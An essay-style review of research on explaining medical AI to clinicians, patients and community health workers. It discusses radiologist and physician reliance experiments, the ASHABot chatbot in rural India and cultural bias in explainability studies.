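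Pafla and colleagues conclude that a system is explainable to the extent that people can probe it, coordinate their work around it and correct it. They call this embodied explainability because they think people come to understand a tool by using it. Neither fluent reasons nor maps of a model's internals provide it. They also warn that researchers who trace those internals supply many of the categories themselves and may then mistake them for the model's own. The warning is fair, but some labels have passed an experimental test. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped a model's "Texas" features for "California" ones, its answer changed to match.

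The scoring rule also shows that a system can be explainable and still be wrong. It counts a missing troponin result as 0, the same as a normal result. A patient with a damaged heart could therefore be left in the waiting room, and "The score is 1.5, and the limit is 2" would be a faithful explanation of why. The chat assistant's first recommendation, not to wait for the laboratory, may have been safer. The rule's advantage is that Priya can see the flaw and ask the clinic to add a field for pending results. Only a study of real patients could show whether the weights are right.

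Pafla and colleagues expect that larger systems could offer the same kind of control if people could edit the intermediate steps. For instance, a language model could fill in the four fields from the nurse's notes, she could correct them, and the rule could calculate the score. They deny that they are simply arguing for linear rules and against language models.

In a second invented scene, patients are waiting while a screen shows ticket numbers 7 and 9, then 31, 27 and 44, and people start to argue. An AI assistant displays "Triage override applied" with a list of factors such as stronger symptoms, but the arguing continues. Then a clerk announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that number 10 comes after them. She adds that anybody who feels worse should come to the desk, which is the most important part for someone with chest pain. Her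 explanation works because it tells people what will happen next and what they can do.

### What radiologists did with the model's reasons

Experiments with clinicians give a more mixed picture of whether a model's reasons help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists in the United States to write a diagnosis for each of 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4 output that gave either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis.

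Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a nearly bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them to notice when the model was wrong. Their figures for how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model cast doubt on this. (The ranges cover outputs with correct and incorrect explanations.)

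| What the radiologists saw | Followed the model when it was right | Followed the model when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a step-by-step explanation as with almost no explanation. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it in 94% of cases if the explanation contained errors and in 91% if it did not. If they had been checking the steps, they should have hesitated more when the explanation contained errors. Instead, they seem to have compared the diagnosis with the scan, and the explanation seems to have made them more willing to accept a diagnosis that matched. However, each of these figures is based on few cases.

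The model was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its steps, instead of 15. Each case counts for five percentage points, so this difference could account for much of the 7.2-point gain. When the researchers kept only cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94% with the steps and 90% with the nearly bare diagnosis, and the steps had no significant effect. However, that analysis removes the cases in which the format could matter most, and a regression that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured the steps. A modest benefit is plausible, but the evidence that it comes from catching errors is weak.

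The list of five diagnoses made radiologists the most likely to follow a wrong answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so people stop thinking of other possibilities. The list differs from the two-sided explanations in the exam experiment, which gave arguments for and against an answer.

A list can still help a doctor who would not have thought of the right disease. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital to diagnose five rare blood disease cases each. The physicians first gave their own diagnosis, then saw a list of ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and finally read the model's reasoning. The list improved the diagnoses of recently trained doctors and doctors in other specialties, but made no significant difference to blood specialists, who had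 done well without it. The reasoning added no significant improvement, although a study of this size could easily miss a small one.

When the list omitted the right disease, the doctors' diagnoses usually stayed the same or got worse, and the reasoning did not prevent this. Yu and colleagues count both outcomes together, so their figures do not show how often the model led a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

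Experience only partly protects against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

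### Sources that only match the topic

Showing the source of an answer seems like a better way to let doctors check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After choosing an answer to a question, they saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer, then kept or changed their own.

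Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. What they did when they disagreed with the system depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported it:

| Situation | A passage seemed to support the system | No passage seemed to support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System right, physician wrong at first: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
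| System wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

No passage could have established a wrong answer, but a passage can be about the right disease and drug without settling the question. Similarly, if the assistant advised the nurse that the chest-pain patient could wait, and cited a guideline passage on how an abnormal ECG can have harmless causes, the passage would be true and on topic but would not show that this patient can wait.

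The second row of the table covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the passages. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably, so persuasion may partly explain the apparent support. The study also had no group that saw the answers without sources. Kim and colleagues did include such a group for general-knowledge questions, and found that sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. The two results are compatible because sources can protect people who notice that the evidence is missing, as the physicians did in 23 of 25 cases, but mislead those who mistake a related passage for proof.

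Chanda and colleagues propose that software should indicate whether a passage proves an answer or is only about the same subject, and should warn users when its search found little. These ideas are also untested, and they would require the software to judge the evidence correctly in the same cases where it has gone wrong.

### Two explanations of one X-ray

Patients and clinicians often need to understand the same result. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) proposes separate explanations for each group in sub-Saharan Africa, where some AI systems diagnose patients or refer them for treatment without requiring a clinician to review the result. Its examples include eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia, software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in places in Tanzania with no radiologist, and chatbots in Ghana that collect symptoms by mobile phone and recommend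 whether to seek care.

Under the proposal, clinicians would receive tools for interpreting the model and information about its training data, its accuracy on patients from the region, and its known limitations. Patients would hear what the system found and why, in plain words and in a language they speak. Someone would also have to tell them that a computer had analysed their data and that they could ask for a person to review the result. A health worker could explain this aloud, which matters for patients who cannot read. Community health workers in rural India have a similar role.

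Brown and Yamoah offer no trial evidence and describe their principles as hypotheses. Telling a patient why the software classified an X-ray as it did is difficult, since perhaps nobody can faithfully explain it. The patient could still receive a valid explanation: "A computer found signs in your X-ray that can mean tuberculosis. It is sometimes wrong, so we will test what you cough up." Human review is also difficult, because clinics often use these systems for lack of a specialist, and Brown and Yamoah do not say how such clinics could provide it.

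The patient's and the clinician's explanations can differ greatly in detail, but they should present the result as equally certain. If the clinician learns that the software misses one case in ten, a patient with a negative result should not hear that she is definitely free of tuberculosis.

### Aspirin and X-ray machines

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. If medicine accepts treatments because trials show they work, it could accept an opaque model for the same reason. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) calls this position the "Validation View". Its supporters hold that the more accurate and reliable a tool is, the less explanation it needs.

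Medical history lends this view some support. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible, because of a plausible theory about how the disease returns, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. The experiments with clinicians also support it. The reasoning that Yu and colleagues showed to physicians added little to a list of names. In the studies by Spitzer and by Chanda and their colleagues, doctors with AI advice did no better than the AI alone, even though both studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed. As models improve, a doctor who overrules them will more often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

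But these were written cases, in which someone had already gathered the relevant facts. At a clinic, the nurse may know that a blood sample went missing or that the patient understates her pain. A model with an excellent average record can still fail on such a patient, and the nurse can notice the failure only if she knows what information the recommendation was based on.

Trial results also generalize less well for software than for drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the debate, quotes the reply that a model's performance may change considerably even between hospitals in the same city, because the patients and the data differ. The comparison with drugs is even weaker for general chatbots. A drug has a fixed composition, a dose and a list of conditions it treats, while a chatbot takes any question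 in any wording, and its developer can replace its model overnight. A trial of one version on questions about skin disease would be poor evidence about the next version's advice on chest pain.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that testing a model and explaining it are compatible. They compare AI to an X-ray machine rather than a drug. Hospitals let only trained staff operate X-ray machines, because someone has to understand how they can fail. They add that an explanation may reveal that a model is implausible before a trial exposes patients to it.

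Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have discharged people who urgently needed care.

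Supporters of the Validation View can answer that the model accurately predicted outcomes under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it for a decision nobody had tested. That is correct, but somebody first has to realise that the new use differs from the tested one. The model would have scored well in a test on past records. A trial of the new use would have exposed the problem, though perhaps only after patients had died. Anyone who saw that the model treated asthma as a good sign could have warned of the problem beforehand.

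Such an explanation doesn't have to reproduce the whole computation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate accounts can improve clinicians' working understanding of a system and help them justify decisions. For the pneumonia model, knowing whether one factor raised or lowered the prediction would have been enough. In other cases, an approximation might hide the factor that matters, so clinicians need to know how closely it matches the model.

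Validated performance is therefore the better basis for deciding whether a clinic should use a tool, and patients can benefit from knowing it too. "In a study of 1,000 people like you, this test missed 20 of the 100 who had the disease" would help someone decide whether to get a second opinion far more than a description of how the model works. That figure would not be enough if the clinic had one specialist appointment left and a model's ranking sent it to someone else. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) argues that fair procedure requires an explanation when AI distributes scarce medical resources. The woman with chest pain could then ask which facts had counted against her, and might point out that her troponin result had not arrived when the model ranked her.

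## Community health workers in rural India

In rural India, the person who explains a health problem to a family is often an Accredited Social Health Activist (ASHA), a woman whom the public health system recruits to work in her own village. Nearly a million women do this job. According to *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2025), each ASHA receives three to four weeks of initial training and then looks after about 1,000 people. She visits pregnant women and newborns, gives advice on vaccines and contraception, and accompanies women to check-ups and births. The government pays her by the task.

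A community health worker's supervisor is an auxiliary nurse-midwife, who has 18 months of training and covers several villages. They typically meet once a week, and asking a question can be humiliating. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) quotes a worker who had entered 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100 and asked her supervisor how to correct the error. He scolded her in front of 15 colleagues, and she stopped asking about her mistakes.

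Families depend on these workers but don't have to obey them, and in strongly patriarchal villages their work often goes unrecognised. An AI system's explanation therefore has to help the worker decide whether to believe an answer and then explain it to a mother-in-law who may not believe her.

### A doll with jaundice

In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed a mock diagnostic app to 35 health workers in western Uttar Pradesh, most of whom had never heard of AI. Each worker used a tablet to photograph a baby doll that the researchers had coloured yellow, and the app displayed a diagnosis such as "severe" jaundice with two charts to explain it. The app contained no model, and the researchers had chosen the results beforehand. It imitated a classifier rather than a generative system.

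The charts were simplified versions of LIME and SHAP charts. LIME is a perturbation method like the one for prompts, but it hides patches of a picture instead of words to estimate which patches counted for or against the result. SHAP divides the credit for a result among the parts of the picture by averaging how much adding each part to different combinations of the others changes the result.

In newborns, jaundice yellows the skin from the head downwards, so yellow palms and soles suggest a severe case. The charts for a severe diagnosis therefore highlighted the hands and feet, while charts for a moderate diagnosis highlighted the shoulders, arms, trunk and legs.

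The workers thought the highlighted parts were the ones with jaundice. When the researchers asked one of them why the foot was not yellow, she said there was less jaundice there. The foot's pale color was meant to show that it had counted against a severe diagnosis. All the workers knew that jaundice affects the whole body, but they overlooked this whenever they discussed the charts.

Colour also confused the workers. The researchers had removed red because health posters use it for danger, but the workers still took green to mean safe, yellow to mean a warning, and grey to mean a lack of blood. One saw a grey patch over the doll's face and concluded that the baby had dark skin. Another saw that the colour scale was three-quarters yellow and concluded that three out of four parts of the child had jaundice. Only one of the 35 workers could use the scale as the researchers intended.

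Many workers also treated the diagnosis as certain. They compared the app to a thermometer, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong". If a chart conflicted with what they knew about jaundice, they doubted themselves. Adding a confidence score didn't help. One worker read "95" as a body temperature in Fahrenheit, then got stuck because the other pictures showed 3 and 2. The Hindi word for "predicted" can also suggest a prophecy, which led one worker to conclude correctly that the result was uncertain and a doctor would make the actual diagnosis.

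During the study, the researchers replaced the colours with circles and written labels. A few workers then came close to the intended meaning, but most still thought they were seeing symptoms.

Despite all this, the workers strongly wanted explanations. They hoped explanations would teach them to recognise jaundice and help them show families that the app had not picked its answer at random. Some already carried picture cards on their visits because people trusted them more with the cards. But one wanted the charts removed unless workers could understand them, and another feared that too much explanation would make villagers panic.

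The workers misread the LIME and SHAP charts as symptoms, but this was a sensible guess about what an explanation should contain. They wanted to know which signs on the baby pointed to jaundice, while the charts showed which parts of a photograph had influenced a model. An explanation such as "The palms and soles look yellow, which is a sign of severe jaundice" would have answered their question, and they could have checked it by looking at the baby.

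The charts also described a calculation that never took place. Okolo and colleagues copied the numbers on the SHAP scale from the software's documentation. Yet they observed that the charts strengthened the workers' trust in the app, although they had no comparison group without charts.

Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2024) tried another approach, explorable explanations, with health workers in India. Ramjee and colleagues describe these as tools that let workers compare what they expect an AI system to do with what it does, and report that the tools reduced over-reliance. With a jaundice app, for example, a worker could photograph a healthy baby wrapped in a yellow blanket. If the app reported jaundice, she would learn, without reading a chart, that yellow cloth can cause a false result.

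This suits an app that takes one photograph and gives one verdict, but it is harder with a chatbot, which may answer the same question differently the second time. The worker also has to think of trying the blanket.

### A chatbot that passes questions on

ASHABot is generative: it runs on WhatsApp, and GPT-4 writes its answers. Ramjee and colleagues built it with Khushi Baby, a non-profit organisation in Rajasthan that trains health workers to use digital tools. In 2024, 20 health workers and 15 nurse-midwives used it for 107 days. It works like this:

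1. The worker types or speaks a question in Hindi, or taps one that the chatbot suggests.
2. Software searches a collection of documents that doctors maintain, which includes the government's training manuals for health workers.
3. GPT-4 writes an answer from the passages that the search finds.
4. If the passages contain no answer, the chatbot replies "I don't know", and the software sends the question to several nurse-midwives.
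5. Once at least three of them have sent relevant replies, the software produces a consensus answer, using a majority vote if they disagree. If there is a tie, it asks more nurse-midwives.
6. The worker receives the consensus answer, and doctors on the research team decide whether to add the new information to the collection.

In a pilot, field staff from Khushi Baby asked 374 questions and judged the replies:

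| Reply | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate and complete | 273 |
| Accurate but incomplete | 17 |
| Inaccurate | 9 |
| "I don't know" | 75 |

When the chatbot answered, it was inaccurate about 3% of the time. Three of the nine errors came from discrepancies in the government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses. But the field staff who judged the answers may have been lenient. Two doctors reviewed 63 and 100 answers. One gave an average accuracy score of 94% and the other 85%.

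The chatbot mostly replied "I don't know" because the software had misheard or mistranslated the question, for instance by turning "ASHA" into the English word "hope", and not because it lacked medical knowledge. The researchers then gave GPT-4 both the Hindi question and its translation. For spoken questions, they also displayed the transcript beside "I don't know". The transcript is a valid explanation of why the chatbot gave no answer, since a worker who sees that it misheard "BCG", the tuberculosis vaccine, as "BCC" can ask again.

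The chatbot let workers send and receive voice messages, which helped those who found Hindi hard to type or read. After testers complained that its Hindi was "too pure", the researchers switched to a translation that staff found slightly easier to understand. They named the chatbot "ASHA Saheli", meaning a female friend of ASHAs, because talking about pregnancy and childcare in front of a man can be awkward.

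Many workers asked about things they would not have raised with a male doctor. But the persona misled some of them about who was answering. One believed the woman's voice belonged to a real person. Another typed a question about menstruation but deleted it because she thought the male field worker who had introduced her to the chatbot would read it. A friendly voice can make it easier to ask, but workers still need to know that software is replying and who else can see their questions.

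### Who can admit to not knowing?

During the main trial, the chatbot replied "I don't know" to 264 of 1,612 clinical questions. Only 19 of these led to a consensus answer, which took 59 hours on average. By then the worker had usually found the answer elsewhere.

The nurse-midwives ignored most of the requests to answer questions the chatbot couldn't. They were busy, nobody paid them for replying, and some considered the questions too basic. Several also worried about their reputation. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said. Most of them didn't reply to questions they couldn't answer. The chatbot could more easily reply that it didn't know, since it had no reputation to protect.

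The chatbot's reply "I don't know" was useful to workers who had someone else to ask. One worker asked about giving an infant too much iron syrup, and when the chatbot couldn't answer, she asked a more senior health officer, who reassured her about an extra drop or two. For a worker beside a newborn who is struggling to breathe, the same reply followed by two days without a further response would be dangerous. It accurately tells her what the chatbot can't answer, but it doesn't help her act unless it also includes someone she can call at once.

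### How the chatbot became an authority

At first, workers tested the chatbot with questions they could already answer and checked some of its other answers with nurse-midwives, doctors or handbooks. The answers passed these checks, so the workers checked less often. Eventually they said that if the chatbot and their nurse-midwife disagreed, they would be more inclined to believe the chatbot.

The workers said they trusted the chatbot partly because its welcome messages named the state health ministry as a partner. One said that "whatever the government says is correct". They also took its "I don't know" replies as a sign of honesty, and assumed that it answered only when it knew.

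Neither reason is a good guide to whether a particular answer is right. The ministry's name is attached to every answer, including the wrong ones. An "I don't know" shows that the chatbot failed to answer a question, but it doesn't help users spot errors in the answers the chatbot does give.

At the pilot's error rate of 3%, about 40 of the 1,348 answers in the main trial would have been inaccurate. This estimate is rough, because the researchers had fixed some faults by then and workers often tapped questions the chatbot had suggested. In the interviews, only one worker reported any answers that conflicted with their beliefs. There were two, and the chatbot was right both times. Some errors therefore probably went unnoticed, even though workers had been warned in training that the chatbot could be wrong.

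One of the two disagreements was about iron tablets. The worker believed people should take them at night after food, while the chatbot recommended the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her nurse-midwife, who wrongly agreed with her. If the answer had come with the relevant page of the training manual, the two women could have checked it together. A source this specific can be a valid explanation because the worker wants to know how anyone knows the advice is right, and she can check the page without understanding GPT-4. Ramjee and colleagues suggest making sources more transparent, but say the idea needs testing.

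Even the right page may be incomplete. Ramjee and colleagues warn that official guidance on contraceptives might stress the benefits and play down the side effects. A worker who knows the government wrote the advice can take this into account, but only if she is willing to question the government.

The chatbot's authority may also have been short-lived, or limited to its most active users. The interviews covered only workers who had asked at least ten questions. When Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) later interviewed 20 workers in southern Rajasthan, 19 had heard of the chatbot, but none had used it in the past month. One blamed her workload, and another said she couldn't afford to use WhatsApp for this.

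### The same advice in four voices

Wadhwa and colleagues tested how the apparent source of a chatbot's advice affects whether workers accept it. They showed 61 workers in Rajasthan mock WhatsApp conversations that gave the same health advice in different voices. One bot stated the advice neutrally, a second cited what most workers in the area did, a third told stories about fellow workers, and a fourth spoke for the health department. Half of the advice was wrong. Some questions were routine, such as when to give a vaccine, and others involved conflict, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth. The workers said whether they would follow each piece of advice.

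| Voice | Right advice followed (routine / difficult) | Wrong advice followed (routine / difficult) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 82% / 86% | 56% / 53% |
| What most workers do | 87% / 71% | 57% / 80% |
| A friend's stories | 75% / 94% | 90% / 100% |
| Health department | 90% / 89% | 9% / 7% |

The percentages imply that workers followed wrong advice from the friend in 34 of 36 cases and from the health department in 2 of 25. The exact rates are uncertain because these numbers are small, but the gap is far too large to put down to chance.

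The workers preferred the friend, the voice that made them least critical. They chose it in 53 of the 61 comparisons in which it appeared, and chose the health department in 11. Participants in the exam experiment similarly gave the highest ratings to one-sided explanations.

An official voice made workers more careful here, although the ministry's name made them trust ASHABot. Some workers said that the formal style slowed them down and reminded them of their training, so they compared the advice with what they had learned. The kind of claim may also matter. A worker who remembers the rule can see that "Health department guidelines say that you should not insist" is false. But "A worker at your health centre stopped insisting" may be true even if stopping was a mistake, so knowing the rule gives her no reason to doubt the story.

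This protection depends on knowing the rule. The workers had 15 years of experience on average, and the questions came from their own training curriculum. On an unfamiliar subject, an official voice might make them more likely to accept a mistake. Something similar happened when the friend said that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. One worker had never heard of this rule, but she agreed because the friend said a colleague had given the same advice, and she thought it might be a recent change.

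The sources in the experiment were all fictitious, and the researchers told the participants so afterwards. The colleagues in the stories did not exist, and nobody had measured what most workers did. In a real chatbot, invented colleagues would make an explanation invalid even if the medical advice was right. An explanation in the official voice would also be invalid if the model wrote "according to health department guidelines" above a sentence that no guideline contains.

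### What the worker tells the family

Sehgal and colleagues studied how workers explain things to the women they advise. Someone from a partner organisation handed each of the 20 workers a phone and said a woman wanted advice. The caller was an actor with a script. In half the calls, she wanted to delay her next pregnancy but was nervous about Antara, a contraceptive injection that lasts three months. In the other half, she had four daughters, and her family wanted her to keep trying for a son. The researchers told the workers about the deception afterwards and asked for their consent.

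Most of the workers repeated health information instead of responding to what the caller had said. When one caller asked how to persuade her husband and mother-in-law, the worker said "We will explain" several times without saying what the explanation would be. Another caller had heard that Antara affects periods, which is a well-known side effect, but the worker told her that nothing like that would happen. Estimates of recovery time after sterilisation ranged from eight days to two months, and nobody said they were unsure.

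When the caller asked about a contraceptive pill, one worker did admit that she didn't know much about it, and went back to recommending condoms. As with the chatbot, the admission was honest, but it would have been more useful if she had said who could tell the caller about the pill.

These were short calls with a stranger, and several workers seemed to think the government was assessing them, so they may do better with families they know. In interviews, some described returning to a household over several days and speaking to the woman and her relatives separately.

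A chatbot's explanation can help health workers address patients' fears. One worker in the ASHABot trial knew two women who feared that Antara injections would make them permanently infertile. The chatbot replied that irregular periods were a temporary side effect and did not mean infertility. The worker explained this to the women and showed them the answer, and they came for the injection the next morning. Unlike a flat denial, the answer acknowledged the side effect and addressed the women's fear.

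But the two women's decision to have the injection doesn't prove that the explanation was good. Sehgal and colleagues argue that such a conversation should be judged by whether a woman can make her own informed choice, including the choice to refuse. This matters particularly in India, which has a history of coercive population control and pays health workers for each sterilisation client they counsel and follow up. A valid explanation would therefore also mention other methods and make clear that the women could refuse. If they agreed mainly because the answer was on a phone and seemed to come from the government, they had come to defer to the chatbot as the worker did.

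The workers in the later study also tried an AI chatbot that played a hesitant woman so they could practice a conversation. Two of them proposed playing its audio to reluctant relatives during home visits. Unless the worker explained that the woman was invented, the relatives might think she was a real patient.

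## Explanations across cultures and languages

Most research on AI explanations tests people very unlike health workers in rural India, and much of it assumes that people everywhere explain behaviour in the same way. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, argue that this assumption is probably wrong. A separate problem arises when one person writes to an AI system in one language and someone else reads the explanation in another. Researchers have measured some effects of this language mismatch, but the cultural difference is still mostly a prediction.

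### Inner states and circumstances

When asked why a nurse helped a patient in trouble, one person may answer that she is caring, and another that looking after patients is her job. People asked why a man robbed a bank may mention his greed or his poverty. Peters and Carman call answers about character, beliefs and desires internalist, and answers about roles, norms and circumstances externalist.

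Peters and Carman cite psychological studies in which participants in the United States mainly explained behaviour by inner states, while participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often explained it by circumstances. Peters and Carman connect this difference with people's tendency to see themselves as separate from others in individualist cultures and as interdependent with others in collectivist ones.

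Explanations of AI mostly cite factors inside the model, such as the features that most influenced a decision, and they often describe these factors as thoughts. Some researchers recommend this because they believe people expect it. Peters and Carman accept that engineers need to know a system's internals to debug it. But they suspect that many laypeople in collectivist cultures, which by one estimate include 70% of the world's population, would find such explanations unsatisfactory and trust them less.

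To show what an alternative might look like, they reworded several explanations from published studies. One came from Wiski, a system that recommends exercises to learners:

- Inner state: "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!"
- Circumstances: "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise!"

Besides changing the style, the new version adds a claim about other users, which could be false even if the exercise suits this learner. If learners preferred it, researchers couldn't tell whether they liked the reference to circumstances or the extra information. In another pair, the new version replaces a statement of how confident the system is with a claim that the result will be correct because the system's task is to find the most likely one. A system can do its task badly, so this version sounds more certain without giving more reason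 for certainty.

The studies that Peters and Carman cite for the basic cultural difference date from 1984 to 1998 and concern how people explain other people's behaviour. Someone who explains a nurse's behaviour by her duties might still want a machine's behaviour explained by its internal workings.

People can usually check circumstances more easily than a generative AI model's inner states, which is another reason, unrelated to culture, to favour explanations that cite circumstances. The most useful explanation of the refused camera claim, that the system did not have the policy, cited a circumstance.

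### What 206 studies tested

In July 2022, Peters and Carman searched three databases for studies that asked people about explanations of AI decisions. They analysed 206, nearly all published since 2019. Of these, 183 focused on internalist explanations, and only 7 considered externalist ones, which cite things like social rules, contexts or functions. None compared how people respond to the two types. In 193 of the papers, the researchers showed no awareness that cultural differences might limit how widely their results apply.

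Almost half of the papers (99) did not report their participants' country or region. Peters and Carman sorted the other 107 by whether the participants came from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries. They also recorded whether the conclusions were limited to the kind of people tested or extended to "users" or "people" in general.

| Participants | Restricted conclusions | Broad conclusions | Total |
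| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only from WEIRD countries | 24 | 63 | 87 |
| From both | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Only from other countries | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 32 | 75 | 107 |

Mixed samples were used in 7 of the 75 papers with broad conclusions and 4 of the 32 papers in the other column, a difference that is not statistically significant. These counts don't support the idea that researchers drew broad conclusions because they had tested a broad range of people.

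A paper counted as drawing a broad conclusion if it contained a single unqualified sentence such as "Users prefer X", even if it was careful elsewhere, so some of the 75 may only reflect the usual shorthand of academic writing. The figures on who took part don't depend on this judgement, and they are lopsided. Half of the 107 papers included participants from the United States.

Peters and Carman then examined 34 literature reviews and found that 28 did not mention cultural differences that might affect the results. One conclusion they consider too broad comes from Miller's survey of the psychology of explanation, which stated that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They cite an experiment in which participants from East Asia preferred more detailed explanations than Western participants did. This suggests that the right amount of detail may vary, but it doesn't refute Miller,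 since a more detailed explanation can still be far from complete.

They also accept that generalising from Western participants to everyone else can be justified. Their review therefore shows that researchers have rarely looked for cultural differences, but it does not show that current explanations fail outside the West. Some more recent studies have the same gap. Ahn and Alikhani's ranking of six explanations and Zhou and colleagues' test of risk warnings both involved only people in the United States.

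Peters and Carman warn against generalizing their argument to whole countries, because people within a country differ widely and sorting them into individualists and collectivists risks stereotyping them. They recommend that researchers ask each participant about nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language and individualist or collectivist values, then test which of these best predicts how the person responds to an explanation.

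### Testing the prediction

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that few studies have compared what people in different cultures want from AI. It also reports that people in several countries valued accessibility in AI for education, but Nigerian participants understood accessibility as the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants understood it as personalisation.

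*The Influence of Content and Explainability*, by Said, Kang and Potinteu, comes closest to a direct test with generative AI. The study examined how 297 people in Germany and South Korea perceived a chatbot based on GPT-4, varying the topic and the "contextual information" that came with its answers. Korean participants trusted the chatbot more, reported better experiences and were more likely to see AI as an opportunity. Participants trusted the chatbot less on debated topics such as migration than on health or entertainment.

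The explanation's effect on people's perceptions also depended on the country and the topic, but the researchers' conference abstract doesn't give the direction or size of these differences. It also doesn't describe the contextual information as a contrast between inner states and circumstances. Koreans trusted the chatbot more, but this doesn't show which explanations they prefer or whether they are better at spotting errors.

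*Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) compared individuals instead of countries. It examined whether people prefer explanations that cite an AI agent's goals or its beliefs. If a household robot prepares a meal, a goal explanation might be that it wanted to feed its owner, while a belief explanation might be that it believed it was close to a usual mealtime.

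The researchers also measured cognitive style. People with an analytic style focus on prominent objects and explain events by the properties of those objects. People with a holistic style pay attention to the whole scene and explain events by how actors and their situation interact, which resembles the externalist accounts that Peters and Carman describe. The researchers found that holistic thinkers tended to prefer goal explanations, while analytic thinkers tended to prefer belief explanations. One might have expected the reverse for holistic thinkers, since a belief explanation such as "it was close to a usual mealtime" describes the situation. Preferences also varied with gender, religious beliefs, education and political party, all of which differ between people in the same country.

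In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition* (2024), the same team asked 468 people to rate explanations of 28 actions by a household robot. Each explanation gave a belief, a goal, both, or only a restatement of the action. People found explanations that gave both a belief and a goal most useful. The participants were the British sample of a wider cross-cultural project, so their ratings can't show whether the preference holds elsewhere.

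The meal example also shows why the cultural prediction is hard to test. Researchers classify "It was close to a usual mealtime" as a belief, which is an inner state, but a reader would probably take it as a statement about the time of day. Adding "The robot believed that" to the start would make it sound internalist without changing the reason.

Words such as "believed" and "thinks" may also affect people because they make a system sound human. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that humanlike design raised trust among Brazilian participants and lowered it among Japanese participants. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil saw the AI as more humanlike than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did. This split does not match the usual division between individualist and collectivist countries.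 If Japanese learners disliked "Wiski thinks", they might be objecting to a machine that sounds like a person rather than to an explanation that refers to inner states.

Even where a cultural match has an effect, the effect can be small. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026), Japanese participants kept somewhat more of an AI-written draft when it left more to context, a style the researchers considered typical of Japan. Their retention score was 0.904, compared with 0.869 for a more explicit draft. Americans' scores did not differ significantly between the two styles.

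No experiment appears to have shown or ruled out the difference that Peters and Carman predicted for AI explanations. A good test would give people in several countries the same facts and vary only whether the wording refers to inner states or circumstances. It would also measure whether people caught wrong outputs, because the explanations people like best often aren't the most helpful.

Without such evidence, a user's country is a poor basis for choosing an explanation. Language models may also be wrong about what people in a country are like. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared personal advice from three AI systems with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local values on a five-point scale, and for Nigeria the gap was 1.85 points. But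 the systems treated Japanese users as more group-oriented than the survey results indicate.

### A complaint in Hindi, an explanation in English

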